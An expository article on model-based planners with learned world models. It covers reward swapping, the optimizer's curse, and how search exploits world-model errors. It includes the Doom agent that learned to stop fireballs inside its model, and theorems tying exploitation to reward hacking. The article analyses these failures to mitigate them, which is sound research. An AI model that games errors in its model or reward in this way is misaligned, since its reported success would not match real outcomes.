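# Changing the Reward of a Model-Based Planner, and the Exploitation of World-Model Errors

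## A planner with a learned world model and a replaceable reward

A model-based planner is a program that chooses actions by predicting their effects. Its *world model* is a function that takes the current state of a system, such as a robot, and a possible action, and predicts the next state. A separate function, the *reward*, scores the states and actions along the way. A search procedure, the *planner* proper, proposes sequences of actions, runs each one through the world model, adds up the rewards and returns the sequence with the highest total. Control engineers have used predictive models in this way since the 1950s (LeCun, 2022, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*). Using a neural network to learn the world model from recorded experience is newer.

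Because the reward is a separate part, an engineer can replace it without changing the world model. This is called a *reward swap*. If it works, a model learned while pursuing one goal can be used for other goals in the same environment, without new data or retraining. This would be useful to anyone who has one robot and many tasks for it.

### The planner's problem

The usual mathematical frame is the Markov decision process. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, set it out as follows. At each time step $t$ the system is in a state $s_t$, and the agent picks an action $a_t$. A transition function gives the probabilities of the possible next states $s_{t+1}$, which depend only on the present state and action. A reward function returns a number $r_t$. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less: with $\gamma =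 0.9$, a reward ten steps away has about a third of the weight of an immediate one. The *return* is the discounted total,

$$J_t = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \gamma^k \, r_{t+k}.$$

Much of the planning literature minimises a cost instead, which is a reward with the sign reversed.

The true transition function is unknown to the planner, so a learned approximation $\hat f$ takes its place. The training data are records of a state, the action taken there and the state that followed. Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, describe the simplest recipe, which adjusts the network until the average squared difference between predicted and recorded next states is as small as possible:

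$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \lVert s_{n+1} - \hat f(s_n, a_n) \rVert^2 .$$

This expression contains no reward, and the argument for swapping rewards starts from there. Moerland and colleagues note that the reward function is technically also part of the model, but is usually easier to learn than the transitions because it adds only one number to the prediction. Here, *world model* refers only to the transitions.

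Given $\hat f$, a reward $r$ and a horizon of $H$ steps, the planner looks for the action sequence

$$\arg\max_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+H-1}} \; \sum_{k=1}^{H} \gamma^{k-1}\, r(\hat s_{t+k},\, a_{t+k-1}), \qquad \hat s_{t+k} = \hat f(\hat s_{t+k-1}, a_{t+k-1}), \quad \hat s_t = s_t .$$

Only the starting state is real. The model predicts each later state from the one before it. The sum is therefore the *predicted return* of a plan, and the total reward the plan earns when executed is its *true return*. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) solve a close variant in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. Their network outputs a probability distribution over next states, so they average the reward over that distribution, and they leave out the discount.

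### Searching with the cross-entropy method

When actions are continuous quantities such as motor torques, no program can try every sequence. A common answer is the *cross-entropy method* (CEM), which samples sequences at random and then concentrates the sampling where the scores are high. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, used it in PlaNet, a system that learned from camera images to control simulated bodies. One planning step in PlaNet goes like this:

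1. The planner sets up a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution for each of the next 12 actions, with mean zero and variance one.
2. It draws 1,000 candidate sequences from these distributions.
3. The world model rolls each candidate forward from the current state, and the planner sums the rewards of the predicted states.
4. The planner keeps the 100 candidates with the highest sums and drops the other 900.
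5. It moves the mean and the spread of each distribution to those of the 100 survivors and goes back to step 2.

After ten rounds the planner returns the mean for the first action. By then it has scored 10,000 imagined futures to choose one action. When Hafner and colleagues replaced the ten rounds with a single draw of 1,000 random sequences and took the best, performance was lower on all six of their tasks.

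This loop uses the reward only in step 3, to give each candidate a score. CEM uses only that score, so the reward function can be a hand-written formula, a learned network or a table. The planner in LeCun's proposal can also follow the gradient of the cost back through the world model to the actions, which requires the cost to be differentiable. In either kind of search, selecting for a high predicted score can lead to *model exploitation*, in which the planner chooses a plan because the model overrates it.

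PlaNet carries out only the first action. It then takes in a new camera image, discards the old distributions and searches again from the state it has reached. This is *replanning*, which control engineers call model predictive control. It limits the damage from prediction errors because each search starts from a new observation rather than from a long chain of predictions. Moerland and colleagues describe planning as keeping a *local* solution, which is valid around the current state and discarded afterwards. A planner that starts each search afresh keeps no plan from the old goal, so its first search after a reward swap already plans for the new goal.

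This holds only if nothing else in the planner depends on the old reward. A search over 12 steps ignores any rewards after the 12th. Longer searches can also do worse. In one running task, Hafner and colleagues gave the planner the true simulator and found that 6 steps were too few, about 8 were best, and much longer horizons hurt performance because there were more sequences to search. They suggest learning a value function, which estimates the rewards beyond the horizon. PlaNet has no value function, but a planner that uses one needs a new one each time the reward is changed, because the estimate is specific to one reward.

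### One cart, two goals

For example, a cart starts at rest at position 0 on a straight, level track. The ends of the track are marked at −2 and +2 metres, but the cart can overrun the marks. Its state is its position and velocity. Each second, the planner chooses to push the cart left, push it right or not push it. A push changes the velocity by one metre per second, and the cart then moves at its new velocity for one second. Suppose the world model has learned this rule exactly.

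The first task is to stop at the left end. A suitable reward is $r_{\text{left}} = -|p + 2| - |v|$, where $p$ is position and $v$ is velocity. It penalizes distance from the mark and speed. The second task is to stop at the right end, so the reward becomes $r_{\text{right}} = -|p - 2| - |v|$. The planner looks three seconds ahead and does not discount rewards. There are 27 possible action sequences, few enough to score them all without CEM. Three of them serve as examples.

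| Pushes | Predicted positions | Predicted velocities | Return under $r_{\text{left}}$ | Return under $r_{\text{right}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left, none, right | −1, −2, −2 | −1, −1, 0 | −3 | −13 |
| right, none, left | +1, +2, +2 | +1, +1, 0 | −13 | −3 |
| none, none, none | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | −6 | −6 |

The top row is the best of all 27 sequences under the left-end reward, and the middle row is the best under the right-end reward. Swapping the rewards changed one sign in one formula. The predicted positions and velocities stayed the same, because the result of a push does not depend on where anyone wants the cart to be. The search procedure did not change either. Only the last two columns differ, and so does the best plan.

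### Where a policy keeps its goal

A *policy* maps a state directly to an action, without search, and a policy network stores that mapping in its weights, the adjustable numbers of a neural network. Suppose such a network learns by trial and error to stop the cart at the left end. It learns to push left when the cart stands in the middle and right when the cart is rolling up to the left mark. Both the effect of a push and the location of the goal have shaped the weights, so there is no separate entry for "−2" that an engineer could overwrite. The network needs further training to stop the cart at the right end. Lutter and colleagues list this restriction to one task among the chief drawbacks of learning without a model. A designer can give the network the goal as an extra input, but the network must then have been trained with goals of that kind.

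Between the two lies a policy that learns inside a world model. The best-known example is Dreamer, a successor to PlaNet from *Dream to Control* (2019). Dreamer runs its policy on imagined sequences of states and adjusts the weights so as to raise the expected discounted sum of imagined rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, files this under *background planning*, since the model does its work during training and not at the moment of choice. A second network, the critic, estimates future rewards. The training target for the critic, in the notation of the textbook-style account *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is

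$$V_t^{\lambda} = \hat r_t + \gamma\left((1-\lambda)\,V(z_{t+1}) + \lambda V_{t+1}^{\lambda}\right),$$

where $z$ is the *latent state*, an internal numerical summary of what the agent has observed, $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, $V$ is the critic's own estimate, and $\lambda$ sets how far the target leans on imagined rewards before it falls back on that estimate. The old reward thus sits in the critic as well as in the policy.

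The world model can still be reused when the reward changes. In the second version of Dreamer, from *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), the world model stays fixed while the policy and critic learn, so their training does not alter its representations. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) used this separation to choose the task after exploration. Its agent, Plan2Explore, first gathered experience without any task reward. The experimenters then supplied a reward function, and a new agent learned the task entirely in imagination, without further interaction with the environment. Each new goal required another round of training, whereas a planner would have needed a new search.

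LeCun's design can plan through the world model or train a policy to reproduce the planner's choices. The policy saves computation when the same task comes up often, but it reflects the cost function the planner was using, so, like any other policy network, it has to be retrained when that function changes.

### The claim of separability

Researchers who build these planners often cite replaceable rewards as one reason to build them. Chua and colleagues write that the model is "reward-independent and therefore can generalize to new tasks in the same environment". Hafner and colleagues write more cautiously that learned dynamics can be independent of any specific task and so have the potential to transfer. Lutter and colleagues write that the model is "ideally" independent of the reward and of the distribution of states and actions in its data, so a designer may change the reward "at will".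 More recently, *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) describes a learned dynamics model as predicting consequences "independently of how those consequences will later be valued".

LeCun, who was chief AI scientist at Meta when he wrote his proposal, builds a changeable objective into a whole architecture for autonomous machines. A cost module gives every predicted state a single number,

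$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\, IC_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\, TC_j(s).$$

The terms $IC_i$ are intrinsic costs, such as damage to the body or low energy reserves. The $TC_j$ are trainable and estimate intrinsic costs further in the future. A module called the configurator sets the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$ for the current task, so that the agent pursues different subgoals at different times.

The design does not allow a free choice of reward, because the intrinsic terms are hard-wired. LeCun wants them to be immutable to prevent a drift towards bad behaviour. A new task can re-weight them but cannot add to them. Dawid and LeCun (2023) write in their lecture notes, *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, that the configurator switches tasks "by configuring all other modules", including the world model, although they also call for a representation of the world that is independent of the task. How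 to build and train a configurator was an open question when Meta AI presented the design in *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022). The proposal also aims for one world model that serves many goals, but it does not assume that the model can stay unchanged when the goals change.

### Two conditions

In the cart example the swap worked at once, and it did so because the example met two requirements in advance.

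The world model must be accurate wherever the new reward sends the planner. The cart's model was exact along the whole track. Suppose instead that all the training data came from runs to the left end, and that a stretch of rail near +1 is sticky. Testing the model on more runs to the left would not reveal the error. Under $r_{\text{right}}$, the plan with the highest predicted reward crosses the sticky stretch, and the cart stops short of the mark. Whether the model can support a new reward depends on *coverage*, which is how well the training data include the states and actions that a given plan would visit. Checking only the winning plan is not enough, because a large enough error on any rejected candidate could have made that candidate the winner. Lutter and colleagues say that their phrase "at will" does not apply to the models of their day. Agents usually collect data while pursuing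 a task, so the data cluster around good behaviour for that task, and the reward cannot be changed freely.

The new reward must also be computable from what the model predicts. Position and velocity are enough to score a stop at either end of the track, but they do not show whether the motor is overheating or the cargo has fallen off. A reward for keeping the motor cool could not be computed from them, however accurate the predictions were. Models that work in a latent state add another difficulty. PlaNet predicts latent states rather than a position in metres, so a formula based on position cannot score them directly. Its planner uses a reward function learned from recorded rewards, and a new task needs a new function of the same kind. Plan2Explore labelled its stored experience with the new reward and trained a reward predictor on the labels. This left the world model unchanged, but it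 required stored experience in which the new reward could be measured.

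## How search selects the errors of a world model

Engineers usually test a world model on held-out transitions, comparing each predicted next state with the recorded one and reporting the average error. These transitions come from the same runs as the training data, so the test measures accuracy only in the states those runs visited. A planner, by contrast, scores many candidate plans, some of them unlike anything in the records, and picks the one with the highest predicted return. An error that inflates the predicted return of one plan in ten thousand barely changes the average error, but it can determine which plan the planner picks.

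### Why the winning plan tends to be overrated

Write $J(a)$ for the true return of a plan $a$ and $\hat J(a)$ for its predicted return. Then

$$\hat J(a) = J(a) + e(a),$$

where $e(a)$ is the error that the world model makes about that plan's return. When $e(a)$ is positive, the model overrates the plan. The planner has only the sum to go by, so a plan can come out on top because it is good, because the model overrates it, or through some mixture of the two.

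This produces a bias even when the model is not optimistic in general. Suppose that for every plan the error averages zero over the different training sets an engineer might have collected. Let $a^*$ be the plan with the highest predicted return. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat J(a^*)] \;\ge\; \max_a J(a) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[J(a^*)].$$

The left-hand inequality holds because the highest prediction is at least as high as the prediction for the best plan, which is right on average. The right-hand inequality holds because no plan earns more than the best plan. So on average, the plan with the highest prediction earns no more than the model predicted, and usually less.

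Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. The paper is about business decisions in which analysts estimate the value of several options and an executive takes the one with the highest estimate. In its simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so an executive who expects to receive it is disappointed by that amount on average. The disappointment grows with the number of options. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) quotes a textbook figure of about two standard deviations for 30 options. PlaNet scores 1,000 candidates in each round of its search, and the highest of 1,000 independent Gaussian draws averages about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. This last figure is only an illustration, because many of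 a real planner's plans pass through the same states, so their errors are not independent.

Real differences between the options reduce the effect, though by less than Smith and Winkler first reported. They published corrected figures in 2007 because of an error in a simulation. When the true values lie one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 rather than the original 0.22, and the executive still picks the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the disappointment is 0.07 and the executive picks the best option 98% of the time.

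### When more search still helps

Disappointment is not the same as a bad choice. Suppose the true returns of the candidates follow a Gaussian distribution with variance $\sigma_J^2$, and the errors are independent and Gaussian with the same variance $\sigma_e^2$ for every plan. If returns are measured from their average, a plan with predicted return $\hat J$ has an expected true return of

$$\mathbb{E}[J \mid \hat J\,] = \frac{\sigma_J^2}{\sigma_J^2 + \sigma_e^2}\,\hat J .$$

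The fraction is positive, so a higher predicted return always means a higher expected true return. When both variances are one, the fraction is one half. The best of 10 candidates then has a predicted return of about 2.18 and a true return of about 1.09, while the best of 1,000 has a predicted return of about 4.58 and a true return of about 2.29. The overestimate more than doubles, but so does the true return, so the larger search still finds a better plan.

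Smith and Winkler's remedy, as Muehlhauser describes it, is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation by Bayes' rule, which pulls high estimates down. In the Gaussian case above, this scales every prediction by the same fraction, so the ranking doesn't change. The ranking changes only when some estimates are noisier than others. A comment on Muehlhauser's post gives an example. One box holds 50 gold coins and has an accurate label. Nine other boxes hold 45 coins each, and their labels are off by a random amount of up to 19 in either direction. When the commenter drew the nine labels, five came out above 50 and the highest was 60. Anyone who trusts the labels takes the box labeled 60 and gets 45 coins instead of 50.

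The errors of a learned world model are uneven in the same way. They tend to be small in states that the data cover and can be very large elsewhere.

### A few badly overrated plans

Suppose that 99% of candidate plans stay within the data. Their true returns are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the world model predicts them exactly. The other 1% leave the data. The model predicts a return of 2 for each of these, but their true return is −1. The planner draws $n$ candidates at random and picks the one with the highest predicted return.

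With probability $0.99^n$ all the candidates are familiar. The winner is then truly the best of them and earns $n/(n+1)$ on average. Otherwise at least one candidate leaves the data, and such a candidate always wins. The expected true return is therefore

$$0.99^n \cdot \frac{n}{n+1} \;-\; \left(1 - 0.99^n\right).$$

| Candidates | Chance that at least one leaves the data | Expected predicted return | Expected true return |
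|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.01 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 63% | 1.63 | −0.27 |
| 300 | 95% | 1.95 | −0.90 |

A little search improves the expected true return, which peaks at 0.75 with six candidates. With 28 or more, the planner does worse than executing a single random plan. The predicted return keeps rising as candidates are added, so an engineer who watched only the predicted return would conclude that more search was working.

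Random tests would probably not reveal the problem. An engineer who executes 20 randomly drawn plans has an 82% chance of finding every prediction exactly right. If the test plans come from the same runs as the training data, the chance is 100%.

The cross-entropy method can increase the share of these plans, because it samples more heavily wherever the last round scored well. With PlaNet's numbers, about ten of the first 1,000 candidates would leave the region the data covers. All ten would rank at the top and make up a tenth of the 100 survivors. If the refitted distribution kept that proportion, the second round would contain about 100 such plans, enough to fill all 100 surviving places. Refitting a Gaussian does not preserve proportions exactly, but the selection favours these plans in every round.

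Suppose the previous reward gave the predicted states of the off-data plans a total of −1 instead of 2. The world model had the same errors under that reward, but the planner rejected the off-data plans whenever it had a familiar one to choose instead. Its expected true return with 100 candidates was 0.99. An engineer could have run the planner under that reward for years without a failure from this error. At worst, the planner would have passed over some plans that were better than the model predicted.

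The sign of an error in return can therefore depend on the reward. In the extreme case, the new reward is the old one with its sign reversed. Every $e(a)$ then changes sign too, so the model now overestimates the return of plans whose return it used to underestimate. The old search tended to avoid those plans, so its good record provides little evidence about them.

### The agent that stopped the fireballs

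The best-known early demonstration is *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which used a learned model of a scenario from the video game Doom. Monsters across a room shoot fireballs, and the player has to dodge them. The reward is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played at random. They trained one network to compress each image into 64 numbers, and another to predict the next compressed image and whether the player dies. They then trained a small controller entirely inside this model, which they called a dream.

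The controller is a policy and does not plan, but training it is still a search. An evolutionary algorithm tries many settings of the controller's 1,088 weights and favours those that keep the agent alive longest in the model, much as CEM favours the action sequences with the highest predicted reward.

In the first experiments, the controller learned to move so that the monsters never fired during some games. If a fireball began to form, the controller's movements made it disappear. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that the model is only approximate and sometimes generates events that break the rules of the game. The controller also received the model's internal state as an input, and the search could find ways to manipulate that state directly. According to Ha and Schmidhuber, such policies usually fail in the real game because they visit states far from the training data.

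To fix this, Ha and Schmidhuber made the dream less predictable. The model outputs a probability distribution over the next compressed image, and a *temperature* setting controls how random each draw from it is. They trained five controllers, each at a different temperature, and then ran them in the real game. The table gives average survival times and standard deviations.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
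|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

In the real game, the controllers with near-perfect scores in the model did slightly worse than a random policy, which survives for 210 steps. The temperature with the highest score in the model was also the worst one in the real game, so one has to play the real game to find the best temperature.

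The top row is weaker evidence of exploitation than the disappearing fireballs. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the model fail to shoot whatever the controller does, because the model never jumps to the outcomes in which fireballs form. Almost any policy scores close to 2,100 there, which gives the search little basis for choosing between them. The chosen policy does poorly in the real environment because the model overrates almost all of them. To make fireballs disappear, the controller had to find particular movements that the model got wrong. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the episode as one in which the agent "optimizes against the quirks of a neural network".

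### Planning as an attack on the model

Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, argue that planning is much like an adversarial attack on the agent's own world model. An adversarial attack on an image recognition network searches for a small change to a picture that makes the network give a wrong answer. Similarly, a planner adjusts the world model's inputs, the actions, until the output looks as good as possible, so a more efficient optimiser is more likely to end up with a bad plan. They suggest this is one reason few planners at the time followed the gradient through the model, although gradient methods are very good at training networks.

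Their first example was a simulated chemical reactor with three valves. They trained a network on about half a million steps of operation under a conventional controller with randomly chosen targets. The task was to raise production from 100 to 130 kilomoles per hour while keeping the pressure below its limit. Starting from the conventional controller's plan, they optimised a 300-step sequence of valve settings with 10,000 gradient steps. The optimised plan moved the valves abruptly. The reactor soon departed from the network's predictions and broke the pressure limit, even though it had only three controls and the network had been trained on so much data.

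On simulated bodies, how much the planner exploited the model depended on the task and the optimiser. In cartpole, where a single force on a cart has to swing up and balance a pole, the model was good after a few episodes and the planner did not exploit it. In half-cheetah, where a two-legged body runs using six joints, gradient-based planning exploited the model easily, and CEM exploited it less. This fits the idea that exploitation gets easier as the number of possible plans grows, though the two tasks differ in more than the number of controls.

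Boney and colleagues' remedy was to penalize unfamiliar plans. They added noise to short windows $x_\tau$ of recorded states and actions and trained a second network $g$, a *denoising autoencoder*, to remove it. The planner then maximises

$$\hat J(a) - \alpha \sum_\tau \lVert g(x_\tau) - x_\tau \rVert^2 ,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. A well-trained denoiser moves its input towards more probable data. It makes little change to a window that resembles past experience and a large change to one that does not, so the second term acts as a charge for leaving the data. In the reactor, the penalized plan reached its targets in about ten hours, much faster than the conventional controller.

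They also tested the penalty on half-cheetah with three well-trained models of the kind introduced by Chua and colleagues. Plain CEM had an average return of 10,955, and adding the penalty raised it to 12,967. Gradient-based planning failed completely without the penalty but reached 12,796 with it. The standard deviations are around 3,000, so the improvement for CEM is less certain than the one for gradient-based planning. The planner replanned after every action, but this did not remove the problem. Each search began from the previous solution, which in effect gave the optimiser more iterations to find errors.

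A penalty network has its own errors, which a planner could exploit instead. Boney and colleagues acknowledge this risk for such networks in general, but argue that a denoiser avoids it because it learns the direction towards familiar data rather than a probability score. Their experiments fit this argument but do not prove it, and used only one kind of reward for each body. The penalty also discouraged exploration. When Boney and colleagues used it throughout training, the half-cheetah learned quickly but stopped improving after about ten episodes.

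The problem also occurs outside simulation. In *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020) review robot arms that plan with a learned video-prediction model. One limitation they list is that the planner can exploit inaccuracies in the model and in the reward function, which makes the robot's performance inconsistent.

### A more accurate model can give worse plans

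Training a world model to a lower average prediction error does little to guarantee less exploitation, because the average does not show where the remaining errors are. Exploitation would stop if prediction error fell to zero everywhere.

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) studied this gap between the two objectives in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. The world model is trained to make the recorded next states as probable as possible, while the planner chooses actions to maximise reward. They trained 1,000 models of cartpole and 2,400 of half-cheetah, and compared each model's prediction accuracy to the reward a CEM planner earned using it. Better predictions tended to go with higher reward on data from expert runs, but there was no clear trend on data spread over the whole range of states and actions. In cartpole, they also tested the controller at each stage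 of a model's training. For the probabilistic networks trained on the widely spread data, reward peaked at a very different stage of training from the one where prediction error was lowest.

They then deliberately searched for a bad model, starting from a cartpole model with which the planner earned a reward of 176. They used the same evolutionary algorithm as Ha and Schmidhuber to change only the last layer of the network, about 1% of its weights. The algorithm optimized for a lower reward, with a large penalty if the model's predictions on held-out data got worse. The reward fell to 98, and those predictions improved slightly. The planned actions stayed similar to the original ones except for a peak at one time step.

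This shows that a standard accuracy test fails to distinguish the two models, or even scores the worse one higher. It does not show that ordinary training produces models like the worse one, because Lambert and colleagues had to search for it.

As a partial remedy, they gave more weight during training to transitions near the best known trajectory. This improved cartpole performance when data were scarce, but performance declined when the training points lay too close to the trajectory, because the model predicted poorly after small departures from it. The method also requires knowing a good trajectory in advance. Changing the reward usually changes which trajectory is good, and the model would then be most accurate near the old one.

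### Planner overfitting

The name *model exploitation* came into use around this time. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) credits the name to Ha and Schmidhuber and to Janner and colleagues (2019). It cites work from 1995 for the older observation that behaviour can succeed in simulation and fail in reality. In 2018, Kurutach and colleagues published a method that trains a policy on several models at once.

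In *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Arumugam, Abel and colleagues use a different name, "planner overfitting", and compare the problem to overfitting in statistics. A planner with many plans to choose from can fit chance errors in its world model, just as a flexible classifier can fit chance patterns in a small training set and then do badly on new data. They restrict the planner for the same reason that statisticians restrict the classifier.

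They prove a bound that makes the trade-off explicit. Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies that the planner may choose from. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy of all, $\rho$ the best one in $\Pi$, and $\hat\rho$ the one in $\Pi$ with the highest predicted return. Then

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\rho) \;\le\; \big[J(\pi^*) - J(\rho)\big] + 2\max_{p \in \Pi} \big|J(p) - \hat J(p)\big| .$$

The left-hand side is what the planner loses by relying on the model. Enlarging $\Pi$ can only reduce the first term on the right, because it may add a better policy, and can only increase the second, because it may add a policy for which the model is less accurate. The example with the off-data plans follows the same pattern, with more candidates helping at first and hurting later. The second term also includes policies that the model underestimates, so the bound can be much larger than the actual loss.

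One way to restrict the planner is to lower its discount factor $\gamma$. The *effective horizon*, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is roughly the number of future steps that matter. Reducing $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.9 cuts it from 100 steps to 10, and fewer policies can then come out as the best one. Arumugam and colleagues repeated an experiment by Jiang and colleagues (2015) on random problems with ten states and two actions. They learned each model from between 5 and 50 short random runs and evaluated the resulting policies with $\gamma = 0.99$. The planner did best with an intermediate discount factor, below 0.99, and the best discount factor rose with more data.

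They found nearly the reverse pattern when the planner assumed that some of its actions would be random. A plan that needs an exact sequence of actions to reach an error in the model is less attractive if some of those actions may not happen. The best amount of randomness was again intermediate, and it fell as the model improved.

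## What can be proved about imperfect models and arbitrary rewards

In Arumugam and colleagues' experiments, restricting the planner reduced exploitation but did not end it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that almost no world model with errors can avoid exploitation altogether when the planner can choose from a large enough set of policies. A second theorem gives how far ahead a planner can look while keeping the damage below a chosen limit.

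### Exploitation as a reversed ranking

Overestimates do no harm as long as the plans stay in the right order, so the paper defines exploitation by order. For a given reward and a given set of policies, a world model is *exploitable* if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad \hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi),$$

where $J$ is the true return and $\hat J$ the predicted one. In other words, $\pi$ earns more when executed, but the model predicts that $\pi'$ will. The planner does not have to choose $\pi'$, since the definition only requires that such a pair exists. It adapts a definition of reward hacking from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), where two reward functions, not two transition models, rank a pair of policies in opposite ways, and one can restate every case of exploitation as a case of reward hacking.

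The main theorem is that if the set of policies contains an *open subset*, any pair of transition models is exploitable unless one model is *trivial* or the two are *equivalent*. A model is trivial if every policy has the same return under it. Two models are equivalent if they put all the policies in the same order, ties included. Policies may choose their actions at random, and the set contains an open subset if, for at least one policy in it, it also contains every policy with slightly different action probabilities.

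The theorem shows that if two models order policies differently, they must rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. This is not a tautology, because without the theorem the models could disagree only about ties, with one ranking $\pi$ above $\pi'$ and the other giving both the same return.

The proof looks at small changes to a policy. Under each model, one direction of change in the action probabilities raises the return fastest. If the two models' directions differ at some policy in the open subset, then some small change raises the return under one model and lowers it under the other. The policies before and after that change are a reversed pair. Otherwise, the directions agree throughout the open subset. With finitely many states and actions, the return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, so agreement on a small region extends to all policies. The two models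 then order all policies the same way, which makes them equivalent.

The reversals also occur among near-optimal policies, not only among bad ones that no planner would choose. The theorem covers the set of policies whose return is within a fixed margin of the best, however small the margin. Slightly changing the action probabilities of the best policy changes its return only slightly, so this set contains an open subset. The set of policies that take one particular action almost every time in each state also contains an open subset, so the theorem covers it too.

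The theorem does not cover a finite list of plans, such as the 1,000 candidates in one round of PlaNet's search. If the true returns on the list all differ, and every predicted return is off by less than half the smallest difference between them, the model ranks the whole list correctly. In one two-state example from the paper, three policies keep the same order under every possible transition model, because one earns the full reward at every step in either state, another earns nothing, and the third earns something in between. The paper leaves open what general conditions would rule out exploitation on finite lists.

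The theorem also does not give the size of the reversals. A tiny error can reverse the ranking of two policies with nearly the same return, and the planner then loses almost nothing. Measuring the possible loss requires a bound on the error in a policy's return.

### How prediction errors add up

The standard bound is the *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. It limits how much the return of one policy can differ between two transition models. Suppose the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and the planner knows the reward function exactly. For each state and action, compare the true probabilities of the next states with the predicted ones. Let $\delta$ be the largest amount of probability that the model puts in the wrong place for any state and action. For example, if a push succeeds with probability 0.90 and the model predicts 0.91, the error for that push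 is 0.01. The original lemma then gives

$$|J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi)| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ enters twice because it is roughly both the number of steps at which an error can occur and the amount of later reward that one error can affect.

This bound can exceed the highest possible return. With $\gamma = 0.99$, no policy can earn more than 100, but for $\delta = 0.02$ the bound is 198. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the excess to the usual proof, which adds another $\delta$ of misplaced probability at every step until the total is more than all the probability there is. They track the overlap between the two models instead. After $t$ steps, the true and predicted distributions still share at least $(1-\delta)^t$ of their probability. Adding up the possible differences in reward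 gives

$$|J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi)| \;\le\; B = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}.$$

For the same numbers, $B$ is about 66. No smaller bound holds in general, because some pairs of models differ by exactly this much. In one such pair, a state truly gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, but the model has a probability $\delta$ per step of moving to a state that gives no reward.

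A planner that picks the best policy under the model can lose up to $2B$, because the model may overestimate the value of the chosen policy by $B$ and underestimate that of the truly best policy by $B$. The bound that Arumugam and colleagues proved has the same factor of two.

### The safe horizon

To ignore small reversals, the paper calls a model *ε-exploitable* if some pair of policies is reversed by more than $\varepsilon$ on both sides. The better policy then truly earns more than $\varepsilon$ extra, while the model predicts that it earns more than $\varepsilon$ less. The errors on the two policies must add up to more than $2\varepsilon$, so at least one of them is larger than $\varepsilon$. If $B$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$, this cannot happen. Setting $B = \varepsilon$ and solving for the effective horizon gives the *safe horizon*

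$$H = \frac{1+\varepsilon}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta} + \Big(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{2}\Big)^2}\,.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest reversal the engineer will accept, in units of return, and $\delta$ is the largest transition error, as above. If $1/(1-\gamma)$ is at most $H$, no set of policies contains a reversal larger than $\varepsilon$.

Suppose the engineer accepts reversals worth one step of full reward, so $\varepsilon = 1$. With $\delta = 0.01$, the safe horizon is $1 + \sqrt{100} = 11$ steps, which corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.91. With $\delta = 0.001$, it is about 33 steps, so cutting the model's error tenfold only about triples the horizon. A safe horizon of 100 steps would require $\delta$ of about 0.0001.

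The safe horizon grows this slowly because the tolerance stays at one unit of return while the total return grows with the horizon. At 11 steps, one unit is about 9% of the highest possible return. If the engineer instead accepts that percentage at every horizon, the safe horizon at $\delta = 0.001$ is 101 steps, so it grows almost in proportion to accuracy.

The formula gives the exact worst case, but typical reversals can be much smaller. The paper compares it with actual reversals in a problem with three states and $\gamma = 0.9$, where the highest possible return is 10. Each policy chooses between two actions and takes the first with the same probability in every state. A pair of models with $\delta = 0.64$ had a largest reversal of 4.35, against a worst case of 8.52. Another pair differed more, with $\delta = 0.81$, but its largest reversal was only 0.66. The models in a third pair,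 with $\delta = 0.14$, ranked these policies in the same order, although the worst case was a reversal of 5.58.

### Shorter horizons for poorer models

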